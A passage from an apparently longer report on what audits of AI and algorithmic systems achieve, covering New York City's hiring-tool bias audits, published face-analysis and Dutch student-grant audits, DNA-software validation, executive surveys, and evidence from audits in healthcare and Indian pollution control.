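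Congress could also override the state laws. A draft federal bill from Anthropic, which leaked in October 2026, would have done this. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubted that the bill was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law.

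## New York City's yearly bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 has required yearly bias audits of hiring tools since July 2023, and researchers have collected the results. The law is about as close as anyone has come to a real test of regular, compulsory ethics audits, because the laws for frontier developers are too new for anyone to tell whether compulsory checks make AI safer. The audits are commissioned from outside auditors, so the law's record is only indirect evidence about audits by a company's own staff.

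### What the law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to software that uses machine learning or similar statistics to score, classify or recommend applicants, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, software does so only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that ranks applicants by score alone therefore needs an audit, while one that uses the same software but gives the score 40% of the weight and an interview 60% probably doesn't.

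Employers and employment agencies are responsible for the audits, not the companies that make the tools. The auditor can't work for the employer or the tool's maker, have a financial interest in either, or have helped build the tool. The city doesn't approve auditors, though, and the fee for the audit evidently doesn't count as a financial interest.

For a tool that picks applicants, the auditor calculates the selection rate of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then uses these rates to calculate impact ratios. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scored above the median. Local Law 144 doesn't require the audit to cover age or disability. Before using the tool, the employer must post the results on its website, along with the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the number whose sex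 or race is unknown. It must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice. They can ask for a different kind of assessment, but the law doesn't require the employer to offer one.

No audit result counts as a failure under Local Law 144. The city's rules include an invented example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". It scores 75% of Hispanic men above the median but only 25% of Asian women, an impact ratio of 0.33. The law would allow an employer to publish that figure and keep using the tool. Other anti-discrimination laws would still apply, and the published figure might help someone sue under them.

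### Who published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for audits in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice. Follow-up emails revealed two reports the students had missed, so an ordinary applicant would probably find fewer.

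These numbers don't prove widespread lawbreaking, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them and don't have to tell anyone what they decided. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have concluded that its tool falls outside the definition, may have put the report somewhere hard to find, or may have broken the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing report proves neither compliance nor a breach. The 14 reports would mean that 70% of covered employers had published an audit if the law covered 20 of those 267 employers, but only 7% if it covered 200. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

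The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent shops, warehouses or restaurants. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider search, which took hundreds of hours over about 18 months and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. One report can cover several tools or jobs. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on the subject, but the team published its data and code for others to check.

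They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. That difference doesn't measure law-breaking either, because tracking software may not score applicants and some of the companies may not hire in New York.

### What a published audit can miss

In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. In several, these applicants far outnumbered the ones included in the calculation. The city doesn't let auditors guess the missing data. This avoids errors like those the ICO found when makers of recruitment tools inferred ethnicity from names, but it leaves these applicants out of the calculation.

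To see how much they could matter, suppose a tool selected $s$ of the $n$ applicants known to belong to a group, and another $x$ applicants are unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to that group, its true selection rate would lie somewhere in this range:

$$\frac{s}{n+x} \;\le\; \text{selection rate} \;\le\; \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Another invented example in the city's rules shows the effect. A tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%). The impact ratio is 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule. The tool also assesses 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them, the Black selection rate would be 170/640, or 26.6%, and the impact ratio would fall to 0.51. If it selected all of them instead, the ratio would be 1.27.

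The 250 applicants of unknown race are unlikely to all be Black. If they had the same racial mix as the other applicants, about 38 of them would be Black. With the white selection rate unchanged, the ratio would fall below 0.8 if the tool had selected six or fewer of those 38. That is a selection rate of at most 16%, compared with 44% for the applicants known to be Black. A difference that large is possible but would need an explanation.

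The published audits show a similar spread. Under the extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could test might really be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants had the same mix as the known ones, the share falls to 28%. Both figures describe what the data can't rule out, not how many tools discriminated. Despite this uncertainty, BABL AI gave verdicts on whether tools had "passed" its standards, even in audits of Eightfold's applicant-matching software that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published BABL AI audit that reported a fail.

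Pooling data from many employers can also hide one employer's results. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The applicants don't have to have applied for similar jobs. If one employer supplies 1% of the applicants and its own ratio for women is 0.6, its data would lower a pooled ratio of 0.95 by less than 0.01. The employer could then post the pooled figure as its audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses. Readers often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data was in its report.

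If there isn't enough real data, the auditor can use test data, for which the city sets no standard. About 16% of the reports used test data. One auditor gave fake applicants scores from a random-number function. Random scores are the same on average for every group, regardless of how the real tool scores people. In another audit, the test data produced identical selection rates for every group. An employer that never asks applicants about their race may therefore get a report showing less bias than an employer that does ask.

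For tools that give scores, the published ratio compares how often each group scores above the median. It can mislead even when the data are complete and genuine, because few employers interview everyone above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The published ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 14 of them are men and six are women, the ratio for interviews is 0.43. An internal auditor could calculate that figure for each job from the employer's own records, but the law doesn't require it.

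### Why the published results look good

Wright and colleagues found audit reports containing a total of 386 impact ratios. They give the share above 0.8 as 96%, although their count of nine ratios below it implies nearly 98%. Gerchick and colleagues examined more reports and found that 53% of audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results are mostly compatible because a full audit contains many ratios. The table in the city's first example has 23. If 3% of ratios fell below 0.8 independently, about half of all audits of that size would include at least one.

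The 96% does not show that New York's hiring tools are fair. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule. Several also said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report with low ratios in two demographic areas before their study began, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in New York.

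Employers have a motive to hide bad results. The city can fine them up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a new violation. At one violation a day, an employer could owe at most about $547,500 a year. A discrimination case could cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for whoever brings it, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a client to risk the fine.

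Selective publication can make audit results look much better than they are. Suppose 50 of 100 audited tools have good ratios and the other 50 have bad ones. If employers publish 90% of the good audits and 10% of the bad ones, the public sees 45 good audits and five bad ones. The published pass rate is then 90%, while the true rate is 50%. Nobody knows the real publication rates in New York, so this calculation can't be used to correct the 96%.

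Even if every employer had published its audit and 96% of the ratios were above 0.8, that wouldn't show that audits had reduced bias, because the tools might have had the same ratios before the law.

### How the city enforced the law

In 54% of the audits Gerchick and colleagues collected, at least one impact ratio was above 1, an error visible to anyone who read the reports. The ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, as the city's definition requires. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for catching such errors.

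In December 2025, the State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, the law's first two years in force. The department had reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department found one problem among these companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones. The potential problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results properly.

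Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and produced about a fifth of the reports in the Gerchick collection. DLA Piper, a law firm, advises employers on the law. Both firms gain if employers expect tougher enforcement, though their accounts of the main figures agree. The 17 problems are potential violations, and it's unclear from the total how many companies they involved. The 32 companies were also among the few that had published anything, so the comparison is not evidence about employers that published nothing.

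The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. This is weak evidence that employers complied, because applicants may not know that a tool has screened them. Complaining was also hard. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's general helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer it was about. The department also seldom used the technical help available from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation.

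The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, stronger reviews of the audits and checks that employers renew them each year. But it declined to investigate why so few people complain or to set up a way to find violations other than through complaints, and it wouldn't commit to fully investigating the 17 potential violations. These refusals matter more than the promises because null compliance hides violations from outsiders, and if the department doesn't look for them either, it will continue to lack evidence whatever employers do.

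Sources disagree about whether the department can start investigations itself. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave it no power to do so. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller interprets the law as allowing such investigations, but says the department rarely used them.

Enforcement may become tougher. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, reports that the department has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among Levine's early priorities. In October, Levine stressed enforcing existing laws as part of the city's AI strategy, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. As recently as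 August, though, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) described enforcement of Local Law 144 as quiet, and warned employers not to mistake this for low risk.

### Publication, detection and hiring

The law has made some employers publish their audits, so job seekers and researchers can read dozens of reports that companies would otherwise have had little reason to release, and anyone can check the arithmetic. But the public record is incomplete. The city has no central collection, and some employers or auditors replaced each old audit with the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues saved permanent copies of the reports they found, except for one that disappeared before they could save it.

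The audits did find disparities. All the ratios below 0.8 that Gerchick and colleagues analysed came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. In 41% of the results with a low ratio, the tool selected a group of non-white applicants, or gave them high scores, at less than four-fifths of the rate for white applicants. The rest followed no clear pattern, and chance probably produced some of them because the audits compared so many small groups. A low ratio in one of these reports is a good reason to investigate, but a high one is weak evidence of fairness because of the missing data, the pooling and the unrealistic cut-offs.

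There is no good evidence on whether hiring became fairer. Of the 25 reports from 2023, 13 had a counterpart from 2024, but the two years' figures are hard to compare. Some of the 2024 audits appeared to use data from the same period as the year before, some mixed old and new data, and others used only newer data. Reports also usually omitted the tool's version. If a ratio rose from 0.78 to 0.85, the maker might have fixed the tool, the auditor might have chosen different applicants, or the employer might have started hiring for different jobs. The collection doesn't cover any tool for long enough, or with consistent enough data, to distinguish these explanations. The 12 missing counterparts are another case of null compliance, since those employers may have stopped using the tools.

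Some employers seem to have stopped using AI hiring tools, or never started. One told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that the law led some employers to avoid the tools altogether, even without enforcement. This is the clearest sign that the law changed anyone's behavior. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to do good by making employers consider what their tools do and whether they need them.

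Whether applicants benefit when an employer drops a tool depends on what replaces it. If an employer drops a tool with an impact ratio of 0.85 and goes back to recruiters whose ratio is 0.7, discrimination increases even though there is less algorithmic bias. Local Law 144 requires no figures on human recruiters, so neither applicants nor the city can make the comparison. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees. To measure what the audits achieved, researchers would also need selection rates from before July 2023, including those of human recruiters, and the same figures from similar employers outside the city.

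## What changed after other audits of AI systems

Some other audits of AI systems are better documented than New York's. Most of these were external or commissioned, and the evidence on companies' internal reviews comes mainly from surveys of executives.

### What followed 341 academic audits

Birhane and colleagues made the widest search. They collected 341 audit studies from computing and related conferences held between 2018 and 2022, then examined selected audits by journalists, campaigners, law firms, consultancies and government agencies.

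They used audit reports and news stories to look for impact, which they defined as any change to the system, the audited organisation or its institutional setting that resulted directly from the audit. Because impact is hard to measure, they deliberately defined it broadly, and even press coverage of an overlooked harm could count. They still concluded that only a subset of audits led to the outcomes auditors want, such as a redesigned product, a recall or a ban. They don't say how large that subset is, so we can't calculate a success rate from their conclusion.

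Journalists achieved the most with their audits. For example, their reporting helped bring about a settlement with the US Justice Department that required Facebook to stop using a targeting tool for housing adverts. Campaign groups often got results through the courts. The American Civil Liberties Union, for instance, won an order stopping algorithmic cuts to support for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho. The impact of academic audits was often unclear, though the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset for training image-recognition models, withdrew it after an audit.

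The impact of commissioned audits was mostly unclear too. HireVue, which sells hiring software, paid the consultancy ORCAA to audit one of its assessments and defined the scope itself. HireVue later said it would stop analysing applicants' faces, but only after a campaign group had filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission, and the complaint may have influenced that decision more than the audit did.

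The comparison between types of auditor is not quite fair. Birhane and colleagues included every academic study they could find at the conferences they searched, but for journalism they looked at ProPublica and The Markup, two of the most prominent outlets for this work. Journalists also produce press coverage by definition. Companies rarely publish their internal audits, so if a company quietly repaired 30 models after its own audits, this method would probably count none of the repairs.

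Successful audits named a specific system and the company responsible, and said what the company should do. The auditors often worked with the people the system had harmed, and put effort into publicising the results as well as measuring the problem. It seemed to matter less whether the audit came before or after launch, or whether the auditor had a contract with the company.

That last point is mildly encouraging for internal audits, because internal auditors can also be specific and demand a particular repair. But Birhane and colleagues note that they may struggle to convince managers to act. The list of features is also based on observation and has not been tested. Even if 80% of successful audits named their target, 80% of failed ones might have done so too.

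### Face analysis before and after a public audit

The clearest early before-and-after comparison involves software that classifies faces as male or female. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii on portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Their study, *Gender Shades*, named the companies and showed that the software misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men.

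Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered. These are the error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | In the first audit? | 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
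| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the original audit released new versions within seven months of it. Their error rates across all faces fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Buolamwini argued that the improvements showed that physics was not the core of the problem, according to Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy*.

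FedScoop calls Amazon and Kairos "a kind of control group". They would be a better one if someone had also tested them in 2017, because the results would show how much they had changed since then.

The average error rate for darker-skinned women at the three named companies fell from 30.0% to 7.5%, a drop of 22.5 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos averaged 26.9% in August 2018, but their 2017 figure is missing. If they had improved by the same 22.5 points without an audit, their 2017 average would have been about 49%, barely better than random guessing. Their products are unlikely to have been that inaccurate, so technical progress shared equally by all five companies probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two groups.

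But progress may not have been equal. Microsoft might have been about to replace its model anyway, or the named companies might have had larger research teams. The choice of companies to audit was not random, and five companies are too few to average out such differences. The named companies also knew what kind of test to expect the second time, so their results on portraits of politicians could have improved more than their software did in ordinary use, where faces are often badly lit or partly hidden.

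Raji and Buolamwini have good evidence that the named companies improved and reasonable evidence that the audit contributed, but no reliable estimate of how much. The audit was also external and highly public. The companies could have run a similar test themselves at little cost. Either they didn't, or the results didn't lead them to fix the software before selling it. Internal auditors who found the same gap would have had to persuade managers to act without the pressure of bad publicity.

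### The Dutch student-grant checks

A public audit can also lead an agency to stop using a system. In the Netherlands, students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant than those who live at home. From 2012, the agency that pays the grants, DUO, used an algorithm to help decide which students to investigate for falsely claiming to have moved out. The algorithm gave higher risk scores to students who were younger, in vocational education or registered close to their parents' address. Staff then chose students for checks, which could include a home visit.

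The algorithm didn't use ethnicity. But in June 2023 journalists reported that nearly all the accused students who had lawyers came from migrant families. Students who hire a lawyer aren't a random sample of those accused, so this was a reason to investigate rather than a reliable measure of bias. The education ministry suspended the algorithm and hired the consultancy PwC to examine the checks.

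PwC concluded in a March 2024 report that the checks had indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background, and the minister apologised. In November 2024 the government announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students, which is about €6,000 each if all the money reaches them.

The link between audit and action is easier to trace here than in the face-analysis case because the ministry publicly responded to specific findings. An external audit got the algorithm suspended. The commissioned audit came after the suspension, but it gave the government an official finding on which to base the apology and the compensation.

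The algorithm ran for about 11 years, and any checks the agency made in that time did not stop it. The agency also lacked data on students' origins, so the non-profit Algorithm Audit later used totals from the national statistics office to measure the disparity more fully. An internal auditor who had looked only at the algorithm's inputs might have correctly reported that ethnicity wasn't among them, but missed the disparity.

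Compensation repairs some of the past harm but doesn't show that later checks are fair. To show that, someone would have to measure how often the new procedure selects students from each background and how many of those selected had broken the rules.

### Audits that comply without doing their job

The laboratory studies of DNA software show how an audit can satisfy a standard without changing the system much. The software estimates how many times more probable the DNA evidence would be if the suspect had contributed to the sample than if they hadn't. An analyst usually has to estimate first how many people's DNA the sample contains, and a wrong estimate can seriously distort the result.

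Jin and colleagues examined five validation studies of STRmix, one of the two leading programs. Its makers say that 91 US laboratories use it. In one study, analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 samples that contained DNA from five people. Yet two other laboratories gave the software the true number, which an analyst in a real case doesn't know.

Invented error rates show why this matters. Suppose the software gives a misleading result for 2% of five-person samples when the analyst enters the right number of contributors, and for 10% when the number is too low. A test that always uses the right number would report an error rate of 2%. If analysts underestimate the number in 25 of 40 real samples, the rate in casework is

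$$\frac{15}{40}\times 2\% + \frac{25}{40}\times 10\% = 7\%$$

ASB 018, the standard for these studies, requires laboratories to evaluate the software's performance and to "address" what the user enters. Because these are separate requirements, a laboratory can meet both without ever testing analyst and software together. One laboratory found cases in which the software wrongly favored excluding a person whose DNA was in the sample. The laboratory stated in its report that a trained analyst would notice the odd intermediate results and correct them, but it hadn't tested whether analysts do.

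The five studies also had weaknesses in their choice of samples and the independence of their testers. Only two built mixtures specifically to test for false matches between relatives, which are more likely because relatives share more DNA than strangers. Some reports also suggest that the software's developers did some or all of the testing.

Jin and colleagues looked for the worst that the standard permits, so they read each requirement as leniently as possible. A real assessor might be stricter. Three of the studies were older than the standard, and only one claimed to comply with it. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this kind of software. Their study doesn't measure how often the software produces wrong results in criminal cases, so it provides evidence about the audits but doesn't prove that the software is unreliable.

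Audit washing can happen without anyone lying. A laboratory can follow a vague standard in good faith, and a judge can reasonably find its compliance reassuring, even though the software performs badly on the kind of sample used as evidence against the defendant. HireVue's critics alleged something more deliberate, that the company had misrepresented what ORCAA's audit showed. In both cases, people could think an audit had shown more than it had.

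When a validation study sets limits, it can protect people. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, federal courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratories had validated. These cases are a good reason to improve the standard rather than abandon it. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards state who must do what, set minimum amounts of testing, and spell out the steps from a test to the decision that should follow.

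A stricter version of one requirement might read: "Analysts who will use the software must estimate the number of contributors in at least 100 samples of each type, without knowing the true number. The laboratory must not use the software on any type of sample for which more than 2% of results are misleading." The figures are invented, but an outsider could check whether a laboratory had complied with a rule like this.

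Laboratories may object that such rules leave too little room for differences in their equipment and casework. Jin and colleagues accept that standards must be practical, but warn that fitting a standard too closely to what laboratories already do can make it ineffective. They suggest giving people outside the laboratories a say in its design. Defence lawyers, for example, have more reason than laboratories to ask for strict limits.

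New York's law gives an exact formula for the impact ratio, but an employer can comply even if its ratio is terrible. To prevent audit washing, a standard needs a clear test, a minimum acceptable result, and someone who will stop a system that falls short.

### What companies report about their own reviews

Surveys are the main public source on how often companies' internal reviews find problems. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) published one on 15 September and said that companies' controls aren't keeping up with their use of AI. In a summary titled *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, Neely (2026), an adviser on AI governance, reports that EY questioned 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. Of the companies that put AI through a formal assurance review, 92% found problems. Neely adds that the reviews changed decisions about deployment.

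If that is right, such reviews often get through the second and third links of the chain from measurement to lasting improvement: they detect a problem, and someone with power hears about it. But the 92% tells us little about how effective a single review is. Suppose each review has a 40% chance of finding a problem and a company carries out five. The chance that the company finds at least one problem is

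$$1 - 0.6^5 \approx 92\%$$

Nearly all such companies could truthfully say their reviews had uncovered problems, even though most of the reviews had found nothing. The figure also counts a missing document the same as a model that discriminates, and it doesn't show whether anyone fixed the problem or whether the company's own staff or a hired firm did the review.

The survey's other results suggest that companies can have formal governance but little control over their AI systems. According to Neely, 98% of the companies had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% couldn't detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems, and 36% had already had an AI incident with material negative effects. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, reports that 47% of decision-makers knew their organisation had bypassed its governance processes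 to deploy AI faster. A review can't find problems in a system that skips it, so the 92% may describe only the systems that went through review.

EY also sells assurance. A deputy leader for AI in its assurance business co-wrote its article on the survey, *AI governance has entered its next phase* (Jackson and McLain, 2026). The firm benefits if readers conclude that AI governance is weak and that assurance reviews find problems. This doesn't suggest that EY invented its figures, but a company that commissions a survey chooses the questions and which answers to put in the headline. EY also has little reason to ask whether cheaper checks by the engineers would have found the same problems.

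The respondents have reasons to give a favourable account, since an executive who paid for a review would rather report that it found something than that it wasted money. They may also not know what happened to the finding afterwards. In an earlier survey, EY (2025) questioned 975 executives with some responsibility for AI and linked stronger governance to better business results. That survey has the same weaknesses despite its larger sample, and the link may exist simply because profitable companies have more money to spend on governance.

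Neely suggests that executives ask when a review last changed a deployment decision in their own company. A company could make that question more useful by having each system's owner write down the planned decision before the review starts. For example, if owners planned to launch 50 systems, and after the reviews the company launched 35 unchanged, repaired 12 before launch and cancelled three, the reviews would have changed 30% of the decisions. To find out whether the changes were improvements, the company would still have to re-test the 12 repaired systems and monitor them in use. This would be much better evidence than an executive's memory, and a company could collect it without waiting for outside researchers.

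### Audit labels and people's trust

An audit can also affect people who never read its findings, because a company can use a label to advertise that it passed. Experiments on such labels have given mixed results. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others in a sample designed to match the population. A label showing that auditors had certified an AI system significantly increased people's trust in it and their willingness to use it. The effect was stronger in high-stakes situations.

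Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In Seal We Trust?*, ran an online experiment and found that seals generally made no difference to trust, although trust did rise among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. One way to reconcile the results is that a label's effect depends on how much people trust whoever is behind it, so a label from an unfamiliar certifier has little effect. Both studies measured reactions to descriptions of AI systems, so they can't show how people behave after months of using a system whose mistakes they can see.

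Even a large and lasting increase in trust wouldn't show that a label is useful, because its usefulness depends on which systems get it. Imagine 100 good tools and 100 bad ones. People are willing to use 80% of the tools with a label and 40% of those without. An audit that works gives the label to 90 of the good tools and 20 of the bad ones. A weak audit gives it to 90 of each.

| | Good tools people would use | Bad tools people would use |
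|---|---|---|
| Audit that works | 76 of 100 | 48 of 100 |
| Weak audit | 76 of 100 | 76 of 100 |

The label affects people in the same way in both rows. An experiment that compared only labelled and unlabelled tools would therefore show the same success for both audits, even though the second leads people to use 28 more bad tools. A better experiment would include tools of known quality and measure whether the label helps people tell good ones from bad ones.

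An audit can succeed by reducing trust. Executives came to distrust AI outputs after internal audit flagged errors, according to a PwC report that Hodge (2026) covered in August in *Execs distrust AI outputs after internal audit flags errors*. This is some of the little evidence on internal audits, but it concerns executives' opinions, and the AI systems themselves may not have changed.

Executives seem less worried in *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* (Gaetano, 2026). In that survey, 84% trusted AI to be accurate, while 26% said internal audits had detected AI errors that had already reached the board or people outside the company. These shares add up to 110%, so if the same executives answered both questions, at least 10% of them trusted AI despite reporting such errors. That is more than a third of those who reported them.

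The 26% figure depends partly on how hard the auditors looked. It is also a mixed result for internal audit, because the auditors found the errors, but only after someone had relied on them. *1 in 4 Execs Admit Financial Reporting AI Errors Have Reached External* (O'Bannon, 2026) likewise describes a gap between what executives believe and what the evidence shows.

Lower trust in an AI system is useful when it makes people check output that needs checking. Suppose a finance team uses AI to prepare figures for its annual report. Checking one figure by hand costs $10 of staff time, and an error that reaches investors costs $500. If the team believes that 1% of the figures are wrong, the expected loss per figure is $5, so checking seems wasteful. An internal audit then finds that 5% are wrong, which raises the expected loss to $25. The team starts to check every figure, and fewer errors reach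 investors even though the AI hasn't improved.

Lower trust can also be a mistake. If the auditors tested only the hardest figures, the 5% would overstate the error rate in ordinary work. The team might then go back to preparing everything by hand and make more errors. To avoid this, auditors should report how they chose their sample and, where they can, how often people make mistakes on the same task.

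## What trials of auditing in other fields show

None of the evidence so far comes from a study that audited some AI systems, left similar ones unaudited and compared the results. Researchers in other fields have come closer by comparing audited and unaudited parts of the same companies, running hundreds of randomised trials of feedback to doctors and other health workers, and testing a new way of choosing and paying pollution auditors in India. Only the comparison within companies is about internal audit.

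### Audited and unaudited units of the same company

*Are Internal Audits Associated with Reductions in Perceived Risk?* (Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues, 2020) compared internally audited business units with matched units that weren't audited. The heads of the audited units perceived a greater fall in risk and a greater rise in performance than the heads of the other units did.

The two units in each pair belong to the same company, so a recession or a new chief executive should affect both. The results also can't simply come from careful companies auditing more.

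The outcome measure is weak because it relies on managers' opinions. A manager who has spent weeks answering auditors' questions may feel safer even if nothing has changed, or may give a better rating to justify the time spent. An audit that uncovers faults can also make a manager more worried about a unit that is improving. The ratings may therefore reflect how much managers trust their units more than how trustworthy those units are.

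Matching is also weaker than random assignment. If auditors picked units after a bad year, some would have improved anyway, and matching accounts for this only if the paired units had equally poor results beforehand. But managers of unaudited units may fix problems because they expect to be audited next, which would make the audits look less useful than they are.

Perceived risk fell more in companies whose audit department had undergone a quality assurance review, and in companies that used the department as a training ground for managers. The second result is a little surprising, because auditors who hope to move into management can be lenient. Perhaps managers listen more to a future colleague, or perhaps well-run companies are more likely both to adopt these practices and to reduce risk.

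### Feedback to doctors

Healthcare has far more trials. In "audit and feedback", someone measures what health professionals do over a period, compares it with a standard, and gives them the results. For example, a clinic might tell each doctor how often they prescribe antibiotics for colds. The person giving the feedback may be a supervisor, a colleague or a researcher, so this isn't always internal auditing. It also usually lacks the formal findings and deadlines of an audit.

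Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, which Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues published in March 2025, covers 292 randomised studies. Most tried to change how doctors prescribed drugs or ordered tests. In the 177 studies that compared feedback with no feedback and measured yes-or-no outcomes, feedback increased how often health professionals followed the desired practice by an average of 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2) and a median of 2.7 points.

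The mean is higher mainly because a few very large gains raise it. For example, ten invented trials with gains of 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 13 and 31 points have a mean of 6.2 and a median of 2.5. In the real data, a quarter of the outcomes showed no gain or got worse, and another quarter improved by at least 8.6 points. The review's mean also gives more weight to larger studies and allows for several outcomes coming from the same study, while its median is the middle value of 558 outcomes.

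A hospital that plans one feedback programme should expect a result nearer the median than the mean. The mean is more useful to a health ministry that funds 200 programmes, because the ministry cares about the total gain.

The gain also depends on the starting point, since people who already do well have little room to improve. The review's odds ratio of 1.47 would raise correct practice from 50% to about 60%, but only from 90% to 93%.

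Effects tended to be larger when feedback

- covered the person's own work, not the team's
- compared it with the best performers or a benchmark
- involved a local champion whom the person already knew
- included discussion as well as a written report
- came with an action plan and help in using it.

Comparing people with the average of all their peers had no significant effect, and neither did the number of indicators. But these patterns come mostly from comparing different trials, and trials that used action plans may have differed in other ways. Trials that directly compared two kinds of feedback support only including a comparison with peers and designing the feedback to help people find and act on the most important problems.

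The evidence conflicts on whether repeated feedback works better. Cochrane found smaller effects when people received feedback repeatedly. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?*, an earlier analysis by Ivers, Grimshaw and colleagues (2014), found the reverse. It estimated a gain of about 28 points for feedback up to once a week and 7 points for feedback given once, but only five comparisons involved such frequent feedback. Hospitals may also repeat feedback when a problem is stubborn, which would make repetition look less effective than it is. This research therefore doesn't show whether a company should audit its AI every month or every year.

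Feedback alone doesn't account for the 6.2 points either, because more than half of the groups in the trials also received education, and 15% received reminders. About 39% of the studies had a high risk of bias, and Cochrane rates the certainty of the average as moderate. The trials measured what professionals did, not whether patients became healthier.

Still, repeated trials have established that feedback usually helps a little. According to Ivers and colleagues, the estimated effect has hardly changed since 2003, when 30 trials had been done. They question whether it is still ethical to spend money comparing feedback with usual care, and would rather test which kinds of feedback work best.

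### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid their own auditors, which doctors who get feedback can rarely do. From 1996, highly polluting plants had to commission a yearly audit and send the results to the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Auditors had to be certified, an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and firms that filed false reports could be disqualified.

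On paper, that is stricter than many arrangements for auditing AI, but it didn't work. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), independent engineers repeated the auditors' measurements. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, fine particles that damage people's lungs, but the repeat measurements, or backchecks, showed that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants at 75% to 100% of the limit, while the backchecks put 19% in that range. Auditors who invented readings presumably chose ones that would pass without looking suspiciously low.

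Some auditors probably never took the measurements. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical plant.

The researchers and the regulator then tested a different system. All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part for two years, and roughly half of them, chosen at random, moved to the new rules:

| Old system | New system | Purpose of the change |
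|---|---|---|
| The plant chose its auditor | The researchers assigned one at random | A reputation for leniency no longer wins clients |
| The plant paid a price it had negotiated | A central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees | The plant can't withhold payment over a bad report, and the fee covers the work |
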